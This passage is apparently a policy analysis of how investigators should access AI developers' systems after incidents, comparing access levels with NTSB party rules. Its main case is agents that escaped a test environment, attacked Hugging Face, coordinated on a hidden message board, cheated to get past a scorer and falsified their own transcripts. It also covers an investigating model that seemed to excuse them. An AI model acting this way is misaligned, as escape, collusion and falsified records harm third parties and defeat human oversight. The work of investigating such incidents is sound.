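Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels (AL1 to AL3) for outsiders who test models for dangerous capabilities, mostly before release. At AL1, evaluators can query the model, including versions with fewer safeguards, and read its reasoning traces. AL2 adds fine-tuning and log-probabilities. AL3 adds activations, gradients, and full reports and transcripts of the developer's own tests. Charnock and colleagues call AL2 "grey-box", meaning partial access to the model's internals, whereas Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the term for access to logs and configuration.

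The levels are an attempt to define the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give. An accident investigator needs different things, as a comparison with the records that Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping for investigators shows:

| What the investigator needs | Lowest level that includes it |
|---|---|
| System prompt and tool permissions | AL1 |
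| Reasoning traces from new runs | AL1 |
| Log-probabilities, to check whether the model wrote a recorded output | AL2 |
| Design of the agent's scaffolding | AL3 |
| Activations | AL3 |
| Logs of the failed run, including tool errors | None |
| The exact version that failed, if the developer has replaced it | None |
| Change logs | None |

The access levels suit investigations poorly because evaluators want to know what a model could do, while investigators want to know why a system did something. Even AL3 would not entitle an investigator to the transcript of the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it, so an investigator who asked for AL3 to see the scaffolding would also be asking for gradients, which would give the developer a good reason to refuse.

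Charnock and colleagues say that companies can mix access levels, and an investigating body should do the same. For the police tip, it could ask for AL1 access to the model, AL3 information about the scaffolding, and the original logs. It would have no obvious need for gradients.

The proposed time is more useful. AL1 and AL2 allow at least 20 business days, following the EU code, and AL3 allows more. Developers have often given evaluators much less time, such as about a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even 20 days may be too short for an investigation. Anthropic did not withdraw its July explanation of the Mythos 5 break-in until September, even though its researchers already knew the systems.

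### How the environment can mislead

A developer that runs the environment can distort what investigators find there, even unintentionally. In July 2026, the publishers suing OpenAI asked the court to penalise it for obstructing their search for evidence. The motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026) describes nearly a dozen disruptions in their first week in the environment OpenAI had set up for inspecting its training data. They said OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches, and that its engineers later erased their programs and results from one machine. They also accused OpenAI of telling the court that it could not readily search its data when it had already done so.

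The publishers also complained about the sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. They said that OpenAI replaced more than a million of them because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. OpenAI also used an AI tool to make over 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. The motion quotes Judge Wang as saying that this made the data unusable.

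These are one side's allegations. OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). But an investigator who loses a week's results has the same problem whether the cause was sabotage or an engineer's carelessness, so the checks should catch both.

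A developer could load a newer or better-behaved model than the one that failed. Investigators can detect this with their own copy of the hash from just after the incident, or by checking the recorded outputs against the loaded model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) using statistical signatures to confirm that the model under audit matches the deployed one. After an incident, this works only while the model that failed is still in service.

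Logs can mislead if the developer leaves out transcripts or chooses the wrong dates. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it added a filter against reproducing articles and books. Logs from after the change could have made the copying look rarer than it had been. Investigators should draw their own random samples from the whole store and test each search on events they already know about. If a search for visa applications finds only 18 of the 20 that the State Department received, either the search or the logs are faulty.

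If the machines are slow, investigators can miss a rare failure because they run too few trials. When a model fails once in 200 runs on average, investigators have a 61% chance of missing the failure in 100 runs, but less than a 1% chance of missing it in 1,000. The two sides should agree on computing capacity before the visit. The investigators can then time the same job each morning and extend the visit by any hours lost.

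A developer that can see the investigators' queries can work out what they suspect and prepare its staff for interviews. This is less damaging than in pre-release testing, where the developer could train the model on the test questions, because nobody can change what happened in an incident. To hide the queries from the developer, a neutral operator could run them and keep a sealed record. The developer could have the record opened if it suspected misuse, which is a fair concern when outsiders use a model without its safeguards.

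These checks would catch most mistakes and crude tricks, but might miss a determined deception. Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of audit and expected only the highest to detect selective disclosure reliably. In January 2026 they thought that level might become feasible in late 2027, if investment began soon.

### Minimum terms for a visit

An investigating body should agree on at least six terms before it relies on what it finds at a developer's premises.

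1. The investigators set the scope. The developer may object to a request on security grounds, but a neutral person should settle the dispute within days. If the developer still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences, meaning that they count the refusal against the company.

2. The visit lasts long enough to test more than one explanation. Twenty business days is a sensible starting point, and much longer than the six days that outside investigators spent at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. The investigating body will need a budget to match. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that even their most basic audit, which lasts from a few weeks to a few months, could cost $300,000 to $600,000.

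3. The investigators use their own tools. The developer can scan the software for malware, but should have to explain in writing why it refuses to install something.

4. The investigators choose which staff to interview, and they speak to engineers without their managers in the room. They should ask early on what the logs leave out.

5. The investigators can return. Until the inquiry closes, the developer keeps the environment, the model version and all intermediate results intact, with a backup that its engineers cannot erase.

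6. The developer redacts as little as possible. It can replace each user's name with a consistent label, such as "User 14", so that investigators can still follow one person through several conversations. It should give a reason for any other redaction, and at least one investigator should be able to compare a random sample of redacted passages with the originals.

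## What access did outside investigators get after the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. AI agents running on those models broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The main attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it announced this the next day.

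OpenAI investigated the incident itself and hired CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to check its main findings. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. METR and Redwood published the terms of their visit, so outsiders can see how much access OpenAI gave them when it could set the limits itself.

### The terms

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI over three visits. The three-person team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist.

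On 29 July the investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resembled questions METR had proposed in an article on how to investigate such incidents.

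OpenAI set the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to an internal software store that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. The scope did not include checking whether 26 June was the first time. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gave a shorter period, 7 to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from those days.

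The investigation also left out three other questions from METR's article: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. The question about training is probably the most serious omission for a safety investigation, because OpenAI would need the answer to stop its next model from doing the same thing.

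METR took no payment. It did accept free credits for using OpenAI's models, and the investigators estimate that they spent about $400,000 worth.

OpenAI agreed in advance that the investigators could publish the scope and general terms of the visit, but it could redact any other information not already public. The private version of the report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. OpenAI commented on drafts, and the investigators made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

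### What changed with each visit

The original plan was a single two-day visit. The investigators worked mainly from transcripts of individual agents and from an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

| Visit | What OpenAI provided | What the investigators could do |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, and the full message board late on the last day | Write a draft, without confident conclusions |
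| 5–6 August | More time, and answers about how it had selected the transcripts | Match messages to the agents that wrote them, and show that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had | Work out the order of events and study nearly all the agents involved |

After the first visit, the investigators sent OpenAI a list of the data they would need to be sure they had seen everything relevant. They also offered to go ahead with the data they already had, if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that collecting the rest would take much longer.

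On the second visit, the investigators measured the gaps in their transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only three of those fifteen to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and traced about a quarter of them. It estimated that the investigators had roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

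OpenAI had selected those transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in. For the third visit, it used a much simpler search for any agent whose transcript mentioned the message board. The investigators then sampled another 100 messages and identified the likely author of 99. Given the sample size, the share of all messages whose likely author they could identify might be as low as about 95%. Many transcripts had gaps or ended early, so the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

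The new transcripts changed what the investigators thought had happened. They had taken the word "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, to be a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was part of the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. They also found that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which their first search for deception had missed. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" on the last visit.

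If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the investigators' report would have been honest but based on transcripts that left out most of the activity. They could measure what was missing only because the message board was a separate record of the same events. An investigating body should look for a second, separate record, such as the victim's server logs or a bill for computing time, before it relies on the first.

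### What the investigators could not do

The investigators could not query the model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. On 28 July, the day before agreeing on the terms of the visit, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and cut off research access to it. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the model either.

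Locking the model away was a sensible way to contain it, but the investigators then could not run the sort of experiment that led Anthropic to change its explanation of the Mythos 5 break-in. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. An investigator with the model could have given it a solvable version of the same task and seen whether it still joined the attack. Instead, the investigators had to infer the agents' motives mostly from their written reasoning and messages. OpenAI kept the weights, so someone could still run the experiment later in a sealed environment if OpenAI agreed.

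The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI's staff collected it. The transcripts showed roughly when each run began and ended, but not when the agent took each action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times in the time available, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see the time. They then asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, and their estimates were within a few minutes of those times.

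OpenAI gave the investigators freer access to its staff. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and described them as forthcoming. One researcher helped them examine another 18.8 million entries from the same storage area as the message board, to confirm that these did not look like messages.

### Reading the evidence with OpenAI's models

Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments a model processes. If they averaged two million tokens each, the whole set would contain about two billion words, and one person reading full-time would need about 65 years to read it.

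The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. They used it to search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them. Other copies of the model then wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis of the results, and the investigators read selected passages. They did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches on the final set.

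This gave OpenAI control over the speed of the investigation. It initially let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute and later raised the limit to 400 million. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, a full search would have taken just over an hour at the first limit and less than seven minutes at the second. OpenAI also had to switch off filters that stopped the model from working with material about hacking.

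Some of the model's mistakes were ordinary, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators wrote that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. They also wrote that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

The model's apparent sympathy for the agents is more worrying. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The copy of Sol that summarised this episode did not make clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another copy review the episode, it suggested that the first summary might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

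GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, running about 5% of the agents. A model trained like the ones it is investigating may accept the same excuses and overlook the same things. It could also deliberately protect them. Wijk and colleagues noticed no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have caught it. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, called the need to use AI to investigate AI a paradox. Jackson and Ford reported that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

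These problems affect some findings more than others. When Sol flagged an agent planning to cheat, a person could open the transcript and check. A finding that something rarely happened is much harder to check. For example, the investigators reported that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks, but warned that their searches could have missed stronger examples. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, but they probably also relied on OpenAI's models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

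An investigating body could reduce the risk by having a model from another developer repeat the important searches. OpenAI might refuse to send its models' raw reasoning to a competitor, but investigators could run a model with published weights on OpenAI's own machines. Hugging Face had already used open models to reconstruct the attack on its side. People should also read some transcripts chosen at random, because a model that chooses every passage can leave out important evidence. Even a careful second search could miss some of the same evidence as the first, since developers train their models in broadly similar ways.

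### What each inquiry could establish

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day METR and Redwood published theirs. According to Forlini, OpenAI's report covered much more of the history, although it was 37 pages long and theirs was 91.

| Inquiry | Period | Main evidence | Best placed to establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April to late July | Its own systems, staff and training records | The full sequence of events, and how training contributed | It was judging itself |
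| METR and Redwood | 26 June to 13 July | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and interviews | How the agents reasoned and worked together | They could not study training or OpenAI's response |
| CrowdStrike | OpenAI gave no dates | Activity in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks | Whether OpenAI had reconstructed the break-in correctly | Readers depend on OpenAI's description of its work |

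Only OpenAI could examine how training had shaped the main model. It reviewed past training runs and found that cheating and serious unauthorised communication between agents became more common during one of them. It also found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had solved. These findings help explain the behaviour, but METR and Redwood had not agreed to check them and did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

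OpenAI also disclosed warnings it had missed. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to one of the tests, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response and said it was still reviewing its processes. A transport investigator would want to interview the people who made those decisions to find out what they knew. METR and Redwood could not do this because OpenAI's safeguards and response were out of scope.

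The outside investigators corrected an important part of OpenAI's account. In July, OpenAI had said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out a way to produce the required answers within hours of setting up the message board. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI also wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published alongside the two reports, that many agents kept attacking after they already had the right answer. Better protection for the answers would not have stopped those agents.

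The two reports appear to conflict on whether agents altered the logs. OpenAI wrote that it had observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which agents had falsified the recorded result of a command. All the examples they found were small and obvious tests. The two teams may have meant different logs, or OpenAI may have meant only attempts that would have fooled a grader. An investigating body with authority over the whole inquiry could have asked OpenAI about this before either report came out.

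Less is known about what CrowdStrike established. OpenAI said in July that CrowdStrike was helping to validate OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done in its own network and Hugging Face's, and of the effects on others. In its technical report, OpenAI added that it had retained experts, including CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. It did not list which findings CrowdStrike had checked or say whether CrowdStrike disagreed with any. OpenAI had announced in July that METR and Redwood would publish their findings, but mentioned no separate report from CrowdStrike.

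CrowdStrike also had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. On 2 September, a week after OpenAI's report, CrowdStrike (2026) announced an expanded partnership in which it would help secure OpenAI's coding agents and use an OpenAI model in its own products. Its checks may still have been sound, since a security company can confirm a sequence of break-ins from technical traces, and Hugging Face, which published its own account in July, could contradict a serious mistake about its systems. But readers would have more reason to trust the checks if CrowdStrike had published what it examined and found.

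### The criticism and the replies

Jackson and Ford credited OpenAI for inviting outsiders, but objected that the company had decided who investigated and what they saw. They also thought three people and six days were far too little for an incident of this size.

The limit on dates excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which also weakened the evidence about the earlier attack. The later attack took place after 13 July, and by 19 July the agents had administrator access to part of the infrastructure. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, so the agents may have been able to change or delete messages before anyone preserved them. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely, because they had never seen an agent succeed in deleting a message and the agents had little reason to try, but they could not check without transcripts from those last days.

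METR also needs developers to keep inviting it. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their report might discourage other companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They stood by their substantive conclusions, but a reader cannot tell which passages they would have written differently.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that METR had no fee to lose and that it used the free credits for the investigation itself. The redaction statement at the top of the report also helps readers. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the investigators mention it, they could have changed the statement, and readers would have known that something was missing. But the statement cannot cover evidence that the investigators never received.

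METR's report is probably the best evidence that OpenAI wanted more than a favourable review. It included findings that OpenAI had not published, such as how many agents joined the attack and how many transcripts contained falsified results. The commentator thezvi (2026) wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report had mostly confirmed what people already knew and left the main questions unanswered, while METR's was far more revealing. OpenAI also supplied another 1,196 transcripts after the investigators pointed out that their first set was incomplete.

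Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an "excellent precedent", and it probably is one for voluntary cooperation. But according to Jackson and Ford, Cotra also argued that the public should not have to rely on companies to volunteer their data. The second and third visits happened because OpenAI offered them. If OpenAI had stopped after the first, the investigators would have had no power to demand the missing transcripts.

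## Should the developer's own engineers take part in the investigation?

An investigating body with the power to demand OpenAI's transcripts would still have had to decide whether to bring the engineers who understood them into the inquiry, question them as witnesses, or deal only with the company's records staff. Congress may have to make this choice soon. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that lawmakers from both parties had proposed such a board.

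GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. If the developer's engineers take part, whether the investigation can be independent depends on what the investigators let them do. US transport investigators have detailed rules on this.

### The party rules

The federal regulation *Parties to the investigation* says that the NTSB's lead investigator may admit organisations whose staff, activities or products were involved in the accident and that can supply qualified technical people. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, has a right to join. Parties cannot send lawyers or anyone who represents claimants or insurers. Where practical, they should avoid sending anyone directly involved in the accident. After the false tip to the Philadelphia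 police, this rule would have kept whoever wrote the model's instructions off the investigation, although investigators could still have interviewed that person.

The investigation of a major air crash can involve more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen parties, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*. They work in groups, each under an NTSB investigator. The guidance attached to the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative* requires members to immediately give that investigator any information they obtain. They sign the group's notes, and anyone who disagrees writes their objection beside their signature. They can comment on the draft factual report but cannot block it. NTSB staff then work out the cause without them. Parties may propose their own findings, which go into the public file.

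A party also has a duty not to withhold relevant information. If it reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must tell the lead investigator and hand over the findings. EU law is weaker on this point. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that providers must investigate their own serious incidents, but that no specific rule requires providers of AI systems to report the results.

### The case for participation

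The argument for including the developer's engineers is that investigators lack knowledge of the particular system, cannot get it from documents alone, and will get it faster from supervised engineers than through a legal fight.

The NTSB's experience supports the claim that investigators lack knowledge. In *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman* (1998), Hall doubted that the agency could finish its investigations in reasonable time without the parties' specialists, unless it had far more resources. A new AI board would probably be in a worse position. It could get much of the engineers' general expertise from outside experts. RAND, a research organisation that reviewed the NTSB in the late 1990s, called the agency "insular" for making too little use of other agencies and universities, Flight International reported. But outside experts would need time and help to learn how one company's systems fit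 together, including details such as which team maintains a filter or that a log omits failed requests.

Evidence is mixed on whether investigators can rely on documents alone. Anthropic's staff found the runs that its first search had missed while they were preparing material for METR, and an outsider reading only the files already collected could not have found them. At OpenAI, however, more transcripts were enough for the investigators to correct their misreading of "PHASEONE". If developers kept the change logs that Ezell and colleagues recommend, investigators would need less help from engineers, but they would still need someone to set up experiments, at least until they learned to use the developer's tools.

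Transocean and ExxonMobil each disputed subpoenas until more than four years after their accidents. The NTSB's investigation of the TWA flight 800 explosion, in which Boeing's engineers took part, led to recommendations on fuel-tank heating within five months. These cases suggest that participation is faster, but the comparison is unfair to subpoenas because only the worst disputes reach an appeal court. Participants can also cause delays. Doug Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator, answered "All the time" when Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999) asked whether participants had ever deliberately delayed, shaded the truth or misled him.

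Investigators can also combine cooperation with legal orders. According to Salon, the NTSB rarely uses its subpoena power, but companies may cooperate quickly partly because they know it could. METR and Redwood had no such power.

Another objection is that taking part gives a company an unfair advantage in litigation. Herlihy said that party members prepare for litigation while they help the NTSB. The Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation* explains that people suing over a crash usually cannot get the wreckage, maintenance records or recorder data until the NTSB finishes. The companies they are suing may have had engineers in the inquiry from the start. The NTSB makes each representative certify that they are not there to prepare for litigation, but a company may eventually use the facts in court, and its engineers will still know what they learned in the inquiry.

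The early look also benefits the public, because a company that learns of a fault can start to repair it. The NTSB considers this one purpose of the party system. It could matter more for AI, since a developer can change a model for all its customers within hours.

### What Boeing's engineers did not know

In July 1996 a Boeing 747 flying as TWA flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people aboard. The NTSB concluded that fuel vapour in the centre tank had ignited. It found that one contributing factor was that the 747 had heat sources under that tank and no means of reducing the heat that reached it (findings reproduced in FAA, 2022).

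Boeing was a party to the investigation, and its civil aircraft division assigned engineers to work with the NTSB full-time. The NTSB asked the company to search for anything about heating problems in centre tanks. The civil division replied that Boeing had no data from tests of heat build-up in the 747's tank. In fact, Boeing's military division had studied overheating in the centre tank of the E-4B, a military version of the 747, and had reported to the Air Force in 1980. GAO's *Transportation Safety* (1999), a letter to Senator Charles Grassley from the investigative agency that works for Congress, traces how the study came to light:

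| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Boeing's civil division tells the NTSB that the company has no such data |
| December 1996 | The NTSB issues recommendations on tank heating without the study |
| December 1997 | A librarian in the military division finds the study during a clear-out, and Boeing gives it to the Air Force as the owner |
| March 1999 | The NTSB and Boeing's civil division first hear of it, at an Air Force meeting |
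| June 1999 | The Air Force gives the NTSB the full study after Grassley's subcommittee intervenes |

The civil division admitted to GAO that it should have found the study in 1996, and blamed human error in the records search. Boeing (1999) announced that GAO had found Boeing did not withhold the study, and quoted Grassley as saying there was no evidence of a conspiracy. But GAO's letter reaches no conclusion about intent. It records that Boeing officials knew of nobody who had withheld the study intentionally.

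Boeing's civil division considered the study of limited use because the two aircraft differed inside. The NTSB's chairman and its director of aviation safety told GAO that having the study would have saved time and resources. They also thought they might have issued some of their recommendations years earlier if they had received it in 1990, when the centre tank of a Boeing 737 exploded at Manila.

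A subpoena might not have worked any better, although critics used the case to argue against letting manufacturers take part. Boeing could have answered it with the same incomplete search and left the study in the library. The engineers who worked with the NTSB came from one division and the study came from another, so their presence could not guarantee that the company had looked everywhere. An investigating body should therefore get a separate signed statement from the company listing which divisions and archives it searched and how. Similarly, one team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board in late May, but an engineer from another team could honestly have told an investigator in June that nobody had seen anything like it.

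Boeing also told the NTSB early in the inquiry that the temperature in the 747's centre tank could not rise above a certain level. Tests by Boeing and the NTSB contradicted this, and the company backed away from the claim. The investigators could test the engineers' claims about the aircraft but had no comparable way to check what the company said about its files.

### The RAND review

By July 1998, before the NTSB knew about the Boeing study, Hall had asked RAND to review the party system. Crashes had become more complex, the possible damages were larger, and some parties wanted to take part in the analysis as well as the fact-finding. Hall resisted this because he thought those left out would trust the result less.

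RAND's report *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the party process worked well in most circumstances, despite conflicts of interest that could damage an investigation or appear to. It recommended strengthening the process rather than abolishing it. According to *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board* (Elias, 2006), RAND wanted consultants and academics to become an integral part of the process, but six years later they still played mostly supporting roles.

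RAND's favourable verdict is useful evidence, but no such review can count the relevant documents that never surface. If the librarian had thrown the study away, the TWA 800 inquiry would have looked like a success for the party system.

Boeing's record in other inquiries is mixed. Hall told an audience of pilots that the company had found a flaw in the 737's rudder through its own tests and reported it to the NTSB, which led to a redesign that cost well over $100 million. But Salon also reported that Boeing and United Airlines had found a 737 with rudder problems during maintenance and ran tests before telling the NTSB, which publicly criticised them.

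Defenders of the party system say the parties keep one another honest. Norman Mineta, who had chaired the House aviation subcommittee, told Salon that every force steering an investigation one way faced "equal and opposite forces". But this can go wrong, as it did after American Airlines flight 587 crashed in November 2001. Elias describes how the airline and the aircraft's manufacturer, Airbus, both lobbied board members over the conclusions. In a split vote, the board put more emphasis on the design of the rudder controls, and less on the airline's pilot training, than its staff had recommended. The board's former chairman, Ellen Engleman Conners, said lobbying had delayed investigations but had not changed an outcome.

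The board may have had good reasons for its decision, since it wanted the stated cause to match its new recommendations. But although the rule kept the parties out of the analysis, they still had access to the people who voted on it. A body that investigates AI failures could forbid private discussion of the cause with its decision-makers and publish every party's written arguments.

### What is different about AI

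Mineta's opposing forces would be weaker in an AI investigation. An airline, an engine maker and a pilots' union can usually understand a good deal of an aircraft manufacturer's evidence. Few organisations have trained a frontier model, and most deployers have no staff who could tell whether a developer's account of its training was complete. A plausible list of disputes shows where the parties would check one another:

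| Disputed fact | Who might want to hide it | Who could contradict them |
|---|---|---|
| The developer changed the model just before the failure | Developer | Deployer, if it recorded model versions or repeated its own tests |
| Training taught the model the behaviour | Developer | Probably nobody outside the company |
| The assistant had too many permissions | Deployer | Tool provider, from its record of what it allowed |
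| The tool carried out a request it should have refused | Tool provider | Deployer, from its own logs |
| A supposedly isolated machine could reach the internet | Cloud host, or whoever configured the machine | Any company that kept network records |

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example of the financial adviser, the firm could blame the provider's poisoned model while the provider blamed the firm's transaction rules, and both could be right. Such a dispute can help investigators, because each company has a reason to produce evidence against the other. But the companies could also agree on an explanation that suits them all, such as an attack by an unknown outsider. Only the developer could say much about training, so the investigators should concentrate their own staff on that part of the investigation.

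A developer may also not understand its model's behaviour. Measurements could settle how hot a fuel tank got, but Anthropic found no definitive root cause for the Mythos 5 break-in when it searched its training records. Its engineers' first explanation was wrong, even though they had the model, the logs and a strong interest in preventing a repeat. Investigators should rely on engineers mainly for facts, such as what ran and what changed, and for help with experiments. They should treat the engineers' opinions about why the model acted as it did as hypotheses to test. The NTSB's separation of fact-finding from analysis is therefore at least as useful for AI as for aviation.

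Another difference is that a developer can alter the system remotely. Investigators can lock wreckage in a hangar, but an engineer who learns that investigators suspect a filter could have it rewritten for every customer within a day. The change may protect the public but destroy the evidence. Engineers who take part should therefore be unable to change the preserved copies. An NTSB party that wants to warn operators about a safety problem must first show the lead investigator a draft. A body that investigates AI failures would need to approve such warnings within hours, because the faulty system may be running on millions of devices.

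### Three possible roles

An investigating body could adapt the NTSB's rules into three roles for a developer:

| | Full party | Technical witness | Records only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which staff | Engineers who know the training, logging or serving systems but had no direct part in the failure, and a coordinator with authority to get answers | Anyone with relevant knowledge, including those directly involved | Records staff and lawyers |
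| What they see | Evidence in their own working group, without other companies' secrets or interviews with colleagues | What they need to answer a question | The requests for records |
| Comments on drafts | Corrections to the factual report, and published proposals about the cause | Corrections to the record of their own answers | Objections about secrets or security |
| What they may tell their employer | Urgent safety information, with the lead investigator's permission, and the rest when fact-finding ends | Their own answers, but not evidence that investigators showed them | Anything they learned from the requests |

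The full party role gives investigators the most help, since the developer's engineers can volunteer information and run experiments every day, but it also lets the developer learn the most about the inquiry. The NTSB's guidance bars participants from passing information to colleagues outside the investigation without permission, and the main penalty for doing so is loss of party status. An engineer who returns to the same office and manager each evening could still easily disclose something by accident. A body investigating AI failures could reduce the risk by having engineers work from its own offices during the inquiry and by making them declare any shares they hold in the company.

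The ban on engineers attending their colleagues' interviews would be stricter than the NTSB's practice. According to AIN's *A glimpse at how NTSB conducts investigations* (2007), an interviewee could keep the FAA out of the room but not the other parties to the investigation. But an engineer who skipped a safety check is less likely to admit it in front of a colleague who reports to the same director.

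Engineers who are only interviewed as witnesses learn much less about the inquiry than those who take part in it, but the investigators have to know what to ask them. Kahl (2001) wrote in *The Book Shelf*, a review of the RAND report for an association of air-disaster families, that NTSB investigators must "ask the right question" and be able to recognise a right answer. If Boeing's civil-aircraft engineers had been witnesses, they would probably still have given the wrong answer about the heating study. Witnesses may also be guarded. AIN reported that an interviewee could bring a representative, and that the NTSB could not promise immunity from prosecution or confidentiality. A body investigating AI failures would have trouble stopping witnesses from talking to their employer's lawyers, so it should assume that the company will hear its questions.

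Having the developer only supply records suits cases in which investigators suspect a crime or deliberate concealment. It keeps the developer's staff furthest from the inquiry, but the investigators must then interpret the files and run any experiments without their help. For most AI failures today, that would probably make the investigation slower and its findings less certain.

OpenAI's role in the METR and Redwood investigation fits none of these. Its researchers answered questions much as technical witnesses would, but the company also commented on drafts of the whole report. An NTSB party can comment on the draft facts, but it gives its views on the cause in a separate public submission. OpenAI therefore had more influence over the text than a party would have and, unlike a party, was not obliged to disclose everything.

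People at the same company can also take different roles. After Anthropic's visa applications, engineers who had no part in the test could have joined the investigation as a party, rebuilt the practice page that failed to load and rerun the model under the investigators' direction. The people who designed the test and reviewed its results could have been witnesses, since they would know why nobody noticed the May application for months. If those witnesses had hidden something, the investigators could have removed the engineers from the investigation and limited the company to producing records.

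### Who else could take part

Deployers are the best candidates for a counterweight to the developer. They meet the NTSB's test for a party, since their products and activities are part of the failure, and they hold logs that could contradict the developer's account. But many depend on the developer for their service and may not want to offend it. They may also lack the background to challenge its account. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that deployers should have access to the provider's validation and testing documents. A deployer that had read them before an accident would be a much more useful party to the investigation.

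Hugging Face would have been an even better counterweight to OpenAI because it had skilled staff and its own record of the attack. It might also have had a claim for damages, but the NTSB's rule applies to the people a party sends. Airlines still take part in NTSB investigations when they may end up in court against a manufacturer. Under the same rule, Hugging Face could have sent its security engineers but not its lawyers.

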